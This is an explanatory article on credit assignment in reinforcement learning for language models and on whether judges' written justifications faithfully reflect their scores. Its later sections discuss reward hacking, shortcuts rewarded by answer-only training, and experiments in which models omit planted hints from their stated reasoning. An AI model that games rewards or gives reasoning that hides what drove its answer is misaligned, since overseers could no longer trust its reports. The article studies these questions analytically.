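# Written explanations of reward and credit in reinforcement learning, and how faithful they are

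## Reward, credit and what a faithful explanation of them would be

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program attempts a task and receives a numerical rating, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after the model has learned to predict and imitate text, to improve its mathematics, its programming and its handling of long tasks such as searching the web. Sometimes the rating comes from checking whether the final answer matches a known one. Where no such check exists, or where developers want a rating for every step, they often have a second language model, the *judge*, produce it. Besides this *score*, the judge can output a *written justification*, a few sentences on why the step helped or harmed.

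Researchers disagree about how much these written explanations are worth. Some expect that a person could read them and notice what the model is learning to do. Others regard them as fluent rationalisations of a score that was produced in some other way. Still others would instead compute an explanation from the reward itself. Much of the dispute depends on what happens to a score between the judge's output and the change in the model, which is mostly arithmetic.

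### From a rollout to an update

The program under training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a language model the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. In tasks with tools it is often handier to count a whole turn, say one search query, as the action. One complete attempt is a *rollout*, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. The *reward* $r_t$ is the number attached to step $t$, and the *return* adds up the rewards from that step onwards:

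$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Language-model training usually sets it to 1, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a reward at the end counts in full for the first token.

A return means little without something to compare it with. Full marks on an easy question are routine; on a hard one they are news. Algorithms therefore subtract a *baseline*, and the natural choice is the *value* of the state, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, the return to expect from there on average. With $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in that state, the *advantage* is

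$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t),$$

and the *policy gradient*, the direction in which training moves the parameters, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that would make action $a_t$ more likely, and $A_t$ is a number that scales it. A positive $A_t$ makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. The formula uses only this number, not the paragraph of reasons a judge may write.

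An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), estimates $V$ with a second network about as large as the policy, which is expensive and hard to train well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. For each question the policy generates a group of $G$ rollouts (64 in the original work), a reward $r_i$ rates each one, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

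$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If one of four rollouts succeeds, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Some accounts of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, uses this version, which would give +0.75 and −0.25. In both versions, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

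### Ten steps and one failure

Suppose a model has to find the year a certain bridge's engineer died. It searches for the bridge (step 1) and opens an article that names the engineer (step 2). At step 3 it mistakenly opens the biography of the engineer's father, who had the same name. In steps 4 to 9 it researches the father well, finding an obituary, comparing it with a parish register and resolving a discrepancy between them. At step 10 it answers with the father's year of death and receives a reward of 0.

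If this was one of the three failures in the group above, all ten steps receive −0.58, so training discourages the careful comparison of sources at step 6 as much as the blunder at step 3. The *credit assignment problem* is to work out how much each step contributed to an outcome known only later. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961 as distributing the credit for success among the many decisions behind it.

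Uniform credit is cruder than it needs to be, but it can still identify the decisive step if enough rollouts differ there. If all four rollouts had the same first two steps, word for word, and ran to the same length, those steps would receive +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which cancels. At step 3, where the successful rollout opened the son's biography instead, training makes the right choice more likely and the wrong one less likely. However, steps 4 to 9 are still penalized because they happened only in the failures.

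Zhang judges that uniform credit works reasonably well when the rollout is a single chain of reasoning with few critical decisions, but becomes steadily less informative in tasks of 10 to 100 turns or more. In these longer tasks, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Rollouts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites.

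A step can also be correct without deserving credit. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the first move alone decides whether the episode earns its reward. Every later move belongs to some optimal policy, but none of them affects the outcome. Crediting these later moves with the success would be wrong, even though each is faultless.

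### Where the number comes from

An *outcome reward* rates only the end result, and a *process reward* rates an intermediate step. According to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a learner with outcome supervision has the full record of what happened at each step but no label for whether the step was right. Process supervision adds that label but requires an expert or a formal verifier to check every step.

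The best-known early comparison favoured process labels, which rate each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the kind of supervision. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, but the test was how well they rated finished solutions. Results in reinforcement learning have been poorer. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

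"Process reward" also covers two quantities that can differ. Lightman and colleagues' labels record whether a step is correct. *Math-Shepherd*, a later method that Zhang describes, avoids human labelling by continuing from the step many times and marking it correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. In the bridge example, step 6 would count as correct under the first method because it compares the sources soundly, but *Math-Shepherd* would mark it incorrect because hardly any continuations from the father's biography reach the right answer.

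Reward models also differ in how they produce the number. A *scalar reward model* is a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, without writing any text. A *generative reward model* writes an evaluation and draws its verdict from it, so only this kind produces text that a person might take for an explanation. Lambert finds that generative models tend to score lower than other types on reward-model tests, while *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that they are more robust on unfamiliar data.

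### What there is to explain

Why an agent took an action and why training reinforced it are different questions. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) address the first in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*. Their agent, HEX-RL, plays text adventure games and identifies the facts in its map of the game world that most influenced its latest move. An answer to the second question has to explain how the text led to a numerical score, how the score led to the applied signal, and how that signal changed behaviour.

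Judge models differ in how closely the reward is tied to the text they write. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the simplest design, in which a program reads the score from the generated text. The judge in *Reward Auditor* (2025) writes an explanation and then a verdict, "A" or "B", but the reward is the log-probability of the verdict token, a measure of confidence that does not appear in the text. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the judge writes criteria, an evaluation and a score from 0 to 10, but a small linear layer computes the actual reward from the model's internal state just before the written score, so the reward can differ from that score.

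Whether a justification can influence a score also depends on which is written first. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) prompts its judge to give the score first, then two to four sentences of reasoning. Language models generate text from left to right, so those sentences can't have influenced the score. The judge runs in a mode that lets it reason before it answers, and that earlier reasoning may have shaped the score, but it isn't the reasoning the prompt asks for. A justification written before the score could influence it, but wouldn't necessarily do so.

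The second link is from the score to the *applied signal*, the number that finally multiplies the gradient for a step. *DeepSeekMath* calls this number the gradient coefficient and treats it as depending on both the reward and the algorithm. It includes GRPO's normalisation, so a rollout with a favourable write-up still gets a negative advantage if the others in its group scored higher. With process rewards, *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores and then gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step to the end, so a well-rated step can get a low advantage because later steps were rated badly. Cheng and colleagues show that the same step scores can produce advantages of opposite sign depending on whether the algorithm adds them up or takes the lowest. PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which sets the gradient for a rewarded action to zero once an update has made that action more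 likely by a set margin.

At the third link, the applied signal changes the model's parameters and therefore its later behaviour. A justification for the penalty at step 3 might read "check which of two people with the same name the page is about", but the update only makes certain tokens less likely in a certain context. Whether the model then checks names more carefully or just opens fewer biographies depends on how that change generalises.

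### Faithful, plausible, valid

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary for judging explanations. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. For a judge, that output is the score or, on a stricter reading, the applied signal. A justification can be faithful to the score but badly misleading about the applied signal.

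Jacovi and Goldberg draw a consequence that much of the field still ignores: human ratings can't measure faithfulness. People who already understood how the model reached its decision wouldn't need the explanation, so what they rate is how reasonable it sounds. A comparison with reference answers has the same flaw. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training judges with human critiques, illustrates what such a comparison does measure. GPT-5.5 breaks the human feedback on a pair of responses into a checklist and matches the judge's claims against it, and the result is

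$$F1 = \frac{2M}{a + h},$$

where $M$ is the amount matched, $a$ the number of claims in the critique and $h$ the number in the human reference. A critique with six claims, three of which match a human list of four, gets 0.6. That is a useful figure for agreement with people. A judge could reach 1.0 with text that had no bearing on its verdict.

They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, not as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. It is better to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of input.

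*Credit validity* concerns the step instead of the judge: the degree to which the credit given to a step matches the difference the step made. Zhang supplies a definition that an experimenter could test. Restore the rollout to the point just before the step, run on once with the actual action $a$ and once with an alternative $a'$, and compare the rewards on average over many repetitions:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau \text{ with } a) - R(\tau \text{ with } a')\right].$$

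Suppose rollouts continuing from the father's biography succeed 5% of the time and those continuing from the son's succeed 65% of the time. The contrast for step 3 is then −0.60. The contrast for step 6 is 0, because a different archive would have left the chance of success at 5%. These values depend on the alternative chosen for comparison. Compared with giving up at step 3, which never succeeds, opening the father's biography has a contrast of +0.05. Zhang therefore treats scores from judges and process reward models as proxies for credit until someone has calibrated them against comparisons like these.

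An explanation can be faithful but false, or true but unfaithful. Suppose a judge gives step 4, the search for the obituary, 2 out of 10 and writes that the source is an amateur's web page, when it is the newspaper's own archive. If the score rises to 8 once someone adds a line identifying the archive, the misreading did produce the low score, and the justification is faithful even though it is wrong about the source. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method of explanation has to work for wrong outputs as well as right ones.

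Suppose a second judge gives step 3 a score of 2 and writes that the model opened the father's page instead of the son's. The model did make that mistake, and it was the decisive error. But the score stays at 2 when someone edits the step to open the right page, and rises only when they shorten the step's long preamble. The justification is therefore accurate about the step but unfaithful to the score, which was caused by the preamble's length and fell on the right step by luck. Someone who checked both justifications against the record of the search would accept the second and reject the first, even though the first is a better guide to what the training is rewarding.

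## The case for having language models write the reasons for credit

Supporters of written reasons argue that they let a developer check a judge's scoring. If step 3 of the bridge search gets only a score of −0.58, the developer can see that training discouraged the step but not why. If the judge also writes that "the model opened the biography of the engineer's father", the developer can open the page, check whose biography it is and, if the judge misread it, overrule the score or rewrite the judge's instructions. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* that a written assessment explains how the current state relates to the goal, while a conventional value estimate is only a number.

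One of their examples shows why written reasons are useful. A language model assesses its own progress through a purchase in WebShop, a simulated online store. In one assessment, it treats a colour as already selected and puts progress at 80%. In another, after the same actions, it describes the colour as merely available and puts progress at 45%. A reader could catch the error in the first assessment by comparing its text with the shop page, but not from the 80% figure alone.

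Supporters also argue that language models have prior knowledge that helps them assign credit. A conventional learner must discover by trial and error which early actions lead to which later rewards, and it needs more attempts as the delay grows. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) argue in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* that a language model can supply much of this information from prior knowledge, for instance that an agent needs wood before it can make a wooden pickaxe. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Nagpal, Dong and colleagues (2025) say that people who inspect agents' behaviour by hand often assign credit better than existing algorithms do, and they propose giving that job to a language model.

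The two arguments are that a judge's knowledge improves credit and that its written reasons let people catch mistakes. Better performance by agents trained on the judge's scores would support the first argument, whatever the quality of the reasons. The second has to be tested on the reasons themselves, but most experiments so far have measured only how well the agents perform.

The methods differ in how they turn text into a training signal. A judge can give a verdict on every step, divide credit for one outcome among the steps or agents that produced it, or attach remarks to particular words in an answer. Some methods use the text directly, without turning it into a score.

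### A verdict for each step

*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to answer questions using a search engine up to four times. After each rollout, a second language model, the critic, which is not itself trained, reads the whole record together with the correct answer. It is told to write a detailed analysis and then give a one or a zero for each search. A search is Good if it contributed to the answer or found partly useful information, and Bad if it repeated an earlier search, went in the wrong direction or was so unclear that it returned incorrect information. In the bridge example, a critic that knew the right year could tell that looking for the father's obituary was a wrong turn, which the searching model could not have known at the time.

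A program reads the ones and zeros, and nothing else in the critic's output enters the calculation. The Good searches in a rollout share a total of 1 equally, while each Bad search gets 0. The final advantage is a mixture,

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = \alpha A^{a}_{i,t} + (1-\alpha) A^{\tau}_{i,t},$$

where $A^{a}$ is the critic's share for the search, $A^{\tau}$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole rollout, and $\alpha$ was 0.25 in the best runs.

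Suppose one of five rollouts succeeds and all five follow the required format. Each failed rollout then has a GRPO advantage of −0.5. If the critic marks two searches in a failed rollout as Good, those two get −0.25 and the rollout's other searches get −0.375, so training still discourages the Good searches, but less strongly. In the successful rollout, whose GRPO advantage is +2, a Bad search still gets +1.5. In both cases, the critic's labels change the size of a search's update but not its direction. The labels matter most when all five rollouts fail in the same way, because the GRPO advantage is then zero and training encourages only the Good searches.

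The critic improved the agents' answers. On four sets of questions that require combining several facts, the 7-billion-parameter agent gave exactly the right answer 38.4% of the time on average with the critic and 35.3% without it. The 3-billion-parameter agent's average rose from 31.0% to 34.3%. Training on outcomes alone collapsed after about 400 steps, whereas training with the critic continued to improve. Much of the benefit came from giving the critic the correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues withheld it, the larger agent's average fell to 36.6%. A bigger critic helped only the smaller agent, although they conclude that bigger critics work better. With the 7-billion-parameter agent, replacing the critic with a 30-billion-parameter model lowered the average to about 37.7%, because of a large drop on one of the four sets.

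They also checked the critics' labels, but on only 20 rollouts. Twelve people rated the searches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best critic, agreed with them about 80% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, the critic in the main experiment with the larger agent, agreed with people about as often as estimates based on ten continuations from each step did. This is useful evidence about the labels, but not about the analyses that preceded them, because a critic that gave the right label for a bad reason would still be counted as correct. Agreement with people also doesn't show that a search changed the outcome; showing that would require replay.

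A single score can also merge things that the text keeps apart. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, leave the model's parameters alone and instead give the agent a memory of past episodes. When the agent reaches a similar situation, a program uses this memory to shift the *logits*, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each action:

$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta \hat{A}(s,a).$$

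The estimate $\hat{A}$ is the average return that followed action $a$ in similar situations, minus the average return for all actions remembered in those situations. The parameter $\beta$ controls how much the memory counts. The returns come from a judge that scores every step after an episode ends.

For tasks on websites, the prompt tells the judge to write what happened after the action, then whether the action was useful, harmful or neutral, how certain the judge is, and finally a score from −3 to +3. A clearly useful action gets +3 if the judge is certain and +2 if it is somewhat uncertain. An action that might be useful gets +1 if the judge is very uncertain. The negative scores work the same way for harmful or useless actions, and 0 is for actions that had no real effect or that the judge can't assess.

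The scale therefore doesn't measure how much an action helped. A click that certainly saved the agent one page load gets +3, while a search that may have solved the whole task gets +1 if the judge has serious doubts. A reader could distinguish the two cases by reading the judge's written assessment. But the memory stores only the state, the action and the return, so someone who later finds a return of about 1 can't see the doubts the judge stated.

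The update also loses some of that uncertainty, because the program divides all the advantages by the largest of them in absolute size before shifting the logits. Suppose the memory holds one example each of two actions, with returns of +1 and 0. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which become +1 and −1. Returns of +3 and 0 give advantages of +1.5 and −1.5, which also become +1 and −1, so a hesitant judgement can move the agent as far as a confident one.

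Li and colleagues tested the method on WebArena, a collection of tasks on realistic websites. Over five attempts at each task, it succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the best alternative that needs no training and 35.6% for an agent without memory. They also report a success rate of 60.0% on a held-out part of WebArena, against 46.1% for WebRL, which does train the model, but the two methods used different underlying models. When both used the same Llama model and learned from separate training tasks, WebRL succeeded more often, at 46.1% to 40.9%, but cost about $9,900, against $200 for Li and colleagues' method.

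The memory doesn't contain the explanations that Li and colleagues give for their examples. In one example, an agent has to find customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. The model at first prefers "Catalog" to "Marketing", with logits of 0.90 and 0.70, and the memory changes these to 0.40 and 1.40. Li and colleagues explain that the reviews are under "Marketing", but a developer who had only the memory would see higher returns for that link and have to work out why. Their other experiments vary how the agent retrieves and applies its memories, and none checks the judge's scores or reasons. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that misattributes credit would make the advantages inaccurate.

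In RePro, the method of Ma and colleagues, the acting model estimates its own progress at every step, without a separate judge. After the task ends, it estimates its progress at each step again, this time given the result. The prompt calls for brief reasoning followed by a list of percentages, which should start near 0, generally not decrease, and end near 100 if the task succeeded. In a short successful rollout, this leaves the model only the middle values to estimate.

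The reward for an action is the rise in retrospective progress that follows it, multiplied by 0.1:

$$r_p(t) = 0.1\,(p_{t+1} - p_t).$$

If progress goes from 0% to 60% to 100%, the first action earns 0.06 and the second 0.04. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so these rewards total at most 0.1 over a whole rollout. The model can earn more than this from other parts of the reward, which give up to 0.2 when its estimates during the task are close to the retrospective ones, up to 0.3 when the two rise and fall together, and 0.1 for a valid format. Success brings a far larger reward. The progress estimates can still affect which steps get the credit, because RePro also compares what happened after different actions taken in the same situation.

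The model writes its reasoning before the percentages, and the reasoning could influence them, but a careful explanation earns the same reward as a few empty words if the percentages are the same. The format check only looks for at least one readable number. If the model gives too few percentages, the program repeats the last one.

Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen model on WebShop with RePro and compared them with models that also estimated their progress as they went but received no retrospective rewards. RePro raised the average success rate over a range of late checkpoints from 67.2% to 76.1% for the smallest model, from 68.2% to 79.7% for the middle one and from 74.7% to 80.5% for the largest. Some of the gain came from a warm-up phase, in which the models imitated successful rollouts that another language model had annotated. With the same warm-up but no retrospective rewards,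 the best checkpoints still scored 4.7 to 6.6 percentage points below RePro's.

These tasks have no objective measure of progress, so they couldn't measure how accurate the progress estimates were. They checked instead whether the estimates were higher in successful rollouts than in failed ones. For the middle model, the gap was 31.6 percentage points with RePro and 1.1 without it. This comparison is biased in RePro's favour, because its retrospective estimates come from a model that already knows the outcome and is told to end near 100 after a success. The comparison model made its estimates during the task, without that information.

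The individual assessments are more informative. In one failed rollout, the model mistakes a Henley T-shirt for the dress shirt it should buy, reports 100% progress and buys the wrong item. A person reading that account could identify the mistake at once, but the training algorithm receives only the percentages.

### Shares of an outcome

In a team, an agent may get a high reward for work that another agent did. In LLM-MCA, a method from Nagpal and colleagues, a central language model splits the team's reward into a separate reward for each agent, based on that agent's contribution. These rewards are then used to train the agents' separate policies. In an extension, LLM-TACA, the language model also assigns each agent an intermediate goal. Nagpal and colleagues report that teams trained with either method perform far better than those trained with earlier methods at simulated foraging, warehouse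 work and a space task with constraints against collisions. They also generated large sets of recorded behaviour, with a reward for each agent at every time step. A researcher could use these to see when the language model credited an agent, but not why.

Explanatory World Models, the method of Corcoll and colleagues, divide a reward among earlier events instead of among agents. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their experiments, reads a record and names the earlier events that plausibly contributed to an outcome. It gives each one an importance between 0 and 1, and a program then moves the reward to those events in proportion:

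$$\tilde{r}_t = R\,\frac{a_t}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the outcome and $a_t$ is the importance of event $t$. Suppose a successful bridge search earns a reward of 1, and the model assigns an importance of 0.8 to opening the son's biography and 0.4 to finding the article that named the engineer. Those steps then receive rewards of 0.67 and 0.33, which still add up to 1.

The program can also repeat the process on the events the model named. In Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools, one episode ended with a total reward of 4.0. The language model traced this to collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. At the next level it named the actions that made those achievements possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe. Neither would have received any credit if the process had stopped after one level.

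Dividing by the total discards the absolute size of the importances. Importances of 0.2 and 0.1 produce the same shares as 0.8 and 0.4, so low values that reflect weak evidence have no effect unless one falls below a set threshold. The method also has nothing to divide when the reward is zero. It could assign credit for a successful bridge search, but it couldn't assign any blame to step 3 in the failed search.

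In one set of experiments, on video recommendations, the prompt asked for step numbers, importance scores and short explanations. If the model writes them in that order, each explanation comes after its score and can't have influenced it. Only the step numbers and scores affect how the reward is divided. Even so, this method gives a person more to inspect than the others do, because it stores a graph that links each outcome to its supposed causes. The graph doesn't depend on the size of the reward, so a developer can change how much an outcome is worth and reuse the graph without asking the language model again.

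Corcoll and colleagues also varied what they asked the language model to count as an explanation. One prompt told it to test whether the outcome would have been less expected without an event. Another asked for an explanation that would stop working if its details changed, and others asked for simplicity or for patterns that apply beyond the case at hand. On records from a video app, every version improved how well, on average, a recommendation model separated videos that users would engage with from those they would skip. The prompt that asked for broad patterns improved this measure most, by 2.0 percentage points, but barely changed the order of the top recommendations. The language model only reasoned about what would follow if an event were missing, and nobody removed the event and ran the episode again.

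The results in games were stronger. When Crafter gave its reward only at the end of an episode, ordinary PPO hardly learned. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, Explanatory World Models got about twice as much reward as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model. In episodes of up to 150 steps, the two methods got similar rewards, which fits the claim that explanations help more as the delay grows.

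Corcoll and colleagues' experiment in WordCraft, a game in which players combine ingredients into new ones, comes closer to testing the explanations themselves. It included an ideal explainer that knew the game's true recipes. On the harder version of the game, agents trained with the language model's explanations scored almost as well as agents trained with the ideal explainer's. This suggests that the language model usually found the right causes, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the agents' scores. The researchers could also have checked the language model's causes directly against the recipes.

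One experiment shows how people can improve a language model's written explanation and check it against the truth. A simulated user left a video app when recommendations became too repetitive, according to a hidden rule. The model proposed that the app should avoid any video sharing a tag with the last five. Applying this rule raised the average return from 3.8 to 6.7. The researchers then extended it to every earlier video in the session, and the return rose to 13.2, against 15.7 for the hidden rule. Most of the second improvement came from longer sessions, since the reward per recommendation fell. Corcoll and colleagues caution against treating the experiment as evidence for redistribution, because it used the rule to block recommendations and didn't redistribute any reward.

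The explanations also depended on what the model already knew. In a simulation based on film ratings, the method did better than training on the reward for each recommendation, but it did worse after the researchers hid the films' names. It also did worse than step-by-step rewards on the video data when the prompt identified videos mainly by anonymous numbers. Supporters hope a language model will contribute prior knowledge, but that knowledge may also lead it to credit an event because similar events usually matter, even if this one didn't.

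### From phrases to tokens

A verdict on a whole step can still be too coarse when an answer is partly right. *Text2Grad* (2025) links the judge's remarks to particular words. A language model first critiques each answer in a set and picks out its good and poor phrases. A reward model learns from these examples to critique new answers and then pick out phrases in the same way. A program finds those phrases in the answer and gives each of their tokens +1 if the phrase is good and −1 if it is poor. All other tokens get 0. PPO uses these numbers as per-token rewards.

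Suppose the answer to the bridge question reads "The engineer, whose bridge opened in 1868, died in 1871", and only the second date is wrong. The tokens for 1868 would get +1 and those for 1871 would get −1. The critique might add that the model confused the engineer with his father. That explanation would be the most useful part for a developer, but the tokens for 1871 would also get −1 if the model had simply miscopied the date.

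*Text2Grad* also contains a calculation that is easy to misread. If PPO's weighting of later rewards falls by a factor of 0.95 with each token, a reward at the end reaches a token 20 places earlier at only 36% of its size. A reward placed on the token itself has its full weight, which is larger by a factor of

$$0.95^{-20} \approx 2.8.$$

The factor of 2.8 is the difference in weighting under an assumed rate of decay, not a measured gain in learning speed or answer quality. PPO's value network also carries information about the ending back to earlier tokens, and GRPO's uniform advantages involve no decay. In experiments with summaries, computer programs and answers to questions, *Text2Grad* outperformed training with a single reward for the whole answer. These results support placing rewards on phrases, but they don't establish whether the critique caused the model to choose those phrases.

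### Text as the signal itself

Other methods never reduce the reasons to a score. In Reflexion, a 2023 method that Li and colleagues used for comparison, the agent writes a critique of its attempt and reads it before trying again. The critique might say to find the key before trying the door. This removes one possible gap between explanation and signal, because a developer can read the exact words the model will receive. It doesn't guarantee that the advice is right or that the model follows it. On WebArena, Reflexion raised average success from 35.6% to 41.1%, but success on the map website fell slightly, from 30.6% to 29.4%, which Li and colleagues blame on misleading feedback.

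The pilot study by Ma and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of such text matters. Before each action, they asked a model to write an assessment of its progress, then included it in the prompt for choosing the action. Success on 256 WebShop tasks fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. When the models first saw examples of progress assessments written with knowledge of the outcome, success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%.

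Ma and colleagues then replaced the assessments in the examples with random percentages and made-up reasons. Success was 57.8% and 45.3%, still slightly higher than without any assessments. For GPT-5.1, more than half of the improvement remained with fabricated assessments. Genuine assessments raised success by a further 1.8 and 2.0 percentage points, or about five tasks in 256. The experiment changed the percentages and the reasons together, so this small difference can't be attributed to the reasons alone.

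*LangMARL* (2026) applies the idea to teams of language-model agents. A language model describes what each agent contributed to the result, and the method uses this feedback to revise the agent's written policy. The paper calls the feedback a language gradient, by analogy with the policy gradient. Another language model has to interpret this feedback, whereas a mathematical gradient gives a direction and size for every parameter. But the criticism and the resulting change are both in plain language, so a person can compare them.

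Hindsight distillation uses a written diagnosis to update the model's parameters. A judge writes what went wrong in a finished rollout. A copy of the model reads this diagnosis and predicts which tokens should have come next, and training moves the original model, which hasn't read it, towards those predictions. The diagnosis comes before the training signal and can affect every token. But the signal is a large set of probabilities, and the diagnosis doesn't state how any of them will change. A developer would have to alter the diagnosis and compare the new predictions with the old ones to find out what the diagnosis contributed.

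Keeping the signal in words may also limit what an agent can learn. Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can teach skills that are hard to put into words, while prompts can convey only what someone has written down. They gave the same retrieved memories to two versions of their agent, to one as text in the prompt and to the other as changes to the logits, which are harder for a person to read. The logit changes worked better on both websites they tested, scoring 52.3% against 48.4% on a shop's administration pages and 57.6% against 54.6% on a copy of Reddit.

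## The case that written reasons are rationalisations

Sceptics can accept that a judge gives useful scores. They doubt the sentences beside the score, and their argument starts from how developers train judges:

1. Training rewards a judge for reaching the right verdict and for nothing else.
2. Many different texts can accompany the same verdict.
3. Training therefore has no way to favour the text that states what actually produced the verdict.

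If a judge's written reasons are rationalisations, they will sound good because the model learned from people who write good reasons, but they will be accurate only by luck.

*R-Align* (2026), which proposes a different way to train judges, describes the usual reward, in which a judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the quality of its written critique. Suppose a judge in training compares a failed bridge search with a successful one eight times and prefers the successful search in six of its critiques. Under GRPO, each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58, and the other two get −1.73. Of the six, a critique that faults the failed search for following the engineer's father would get the same +0.58 as one that faults it for having too long a preamble.

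*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes the same point about models that solve science problems. When the reward depends only on matching the final answer, a model earns the same reward whether it derived the answer or guessed it and then checked it. The paper conjectures that this is why models take shortcuts, but doesn't demonstrate it.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The claim about training applies to judges that developers train on verdicts, but not to the critic in *CriticSearch* or the Claude model that Corcoll and colleagues used, which nobody trained for the job. General-purpose models like these learned to explain things largely by imitating human writing, which favours text that resembles a good human reason. The sceptics' conclusion still holds, but because of imitation rather than training on verdicts.

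Developers can also reward the reasons. *R-Align* rewards the judge only if its verdict is correct and a second model approves its written judgement. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team and Fudan University, measures how well a judge's reasons match human ones and finds that training on verdicts alone makes the match worse. Rewarding the match as well reversed the decline and improved the verdicts by an average of 5% over training on verdicts alone. The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a strong term for disagreement with human reasons. As Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction implies, a judge could learn to write the reasons people give while still reaching its verdict in some other way.

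The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "many texts fit one verdict" to "training can't favour the true one". It assumes that the text doesn't influence the verdict. If a judge writes its critique first and the verdict depends on it, spotting the father's biography will lead to the right verdict more often than complaining about the preamble will. Over thousands of comparisons, training would reinforce looking for such mistakes, even though the reward depends only on the verdict.

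The influence of written reasoning seems to depend on the task. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), it does more to determine the answer on computationally heavier problems and in models tuned for reasoning, while larger models without that tuning tend to bypass it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that models often write out a reward hack when it takes several steps of reasoning, but often don't when it is simple. A judge may need written reasoning to work out that a biography belongs to the wrong man, but probably doesn't need it to notice a repeated search.

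Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a yes-or-no decision of this sort. A Qwen model reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent, either at once or after writing out its reasoning. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the decision from the model's internal state, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 scored by a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's score was still below 0.7 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.98 only at the end. This is evidence that the model did not decide in advance and justify the decision afterwards, although the probes found a modest early signal in longer conversations.

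A probe can show when a decision becomes readable but not what caused it, so Mendi and Bent also interfered with the reasoning. Many decisions changed when they cut it off halfway, and even more changed when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model towards speaking, as it almost always does without reasoning. The content of the reasoning also had a modest effect, since keeping the real first half left decisions closer to the original ones than filler did.

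So the sceptics can't draw their conclusion from the training objective alone. It is harder to answer their narrower claim that a reason can influence a verdict and still leave out something that influenced it more.

### What models leave out

Experimenters can test for omissions by planting a cause themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known test of this kind, published by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They added hints to exam-style multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU and GPQA. The six types of hint included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key apparently left in the question's metadata. If a model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Accounts that left out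 the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

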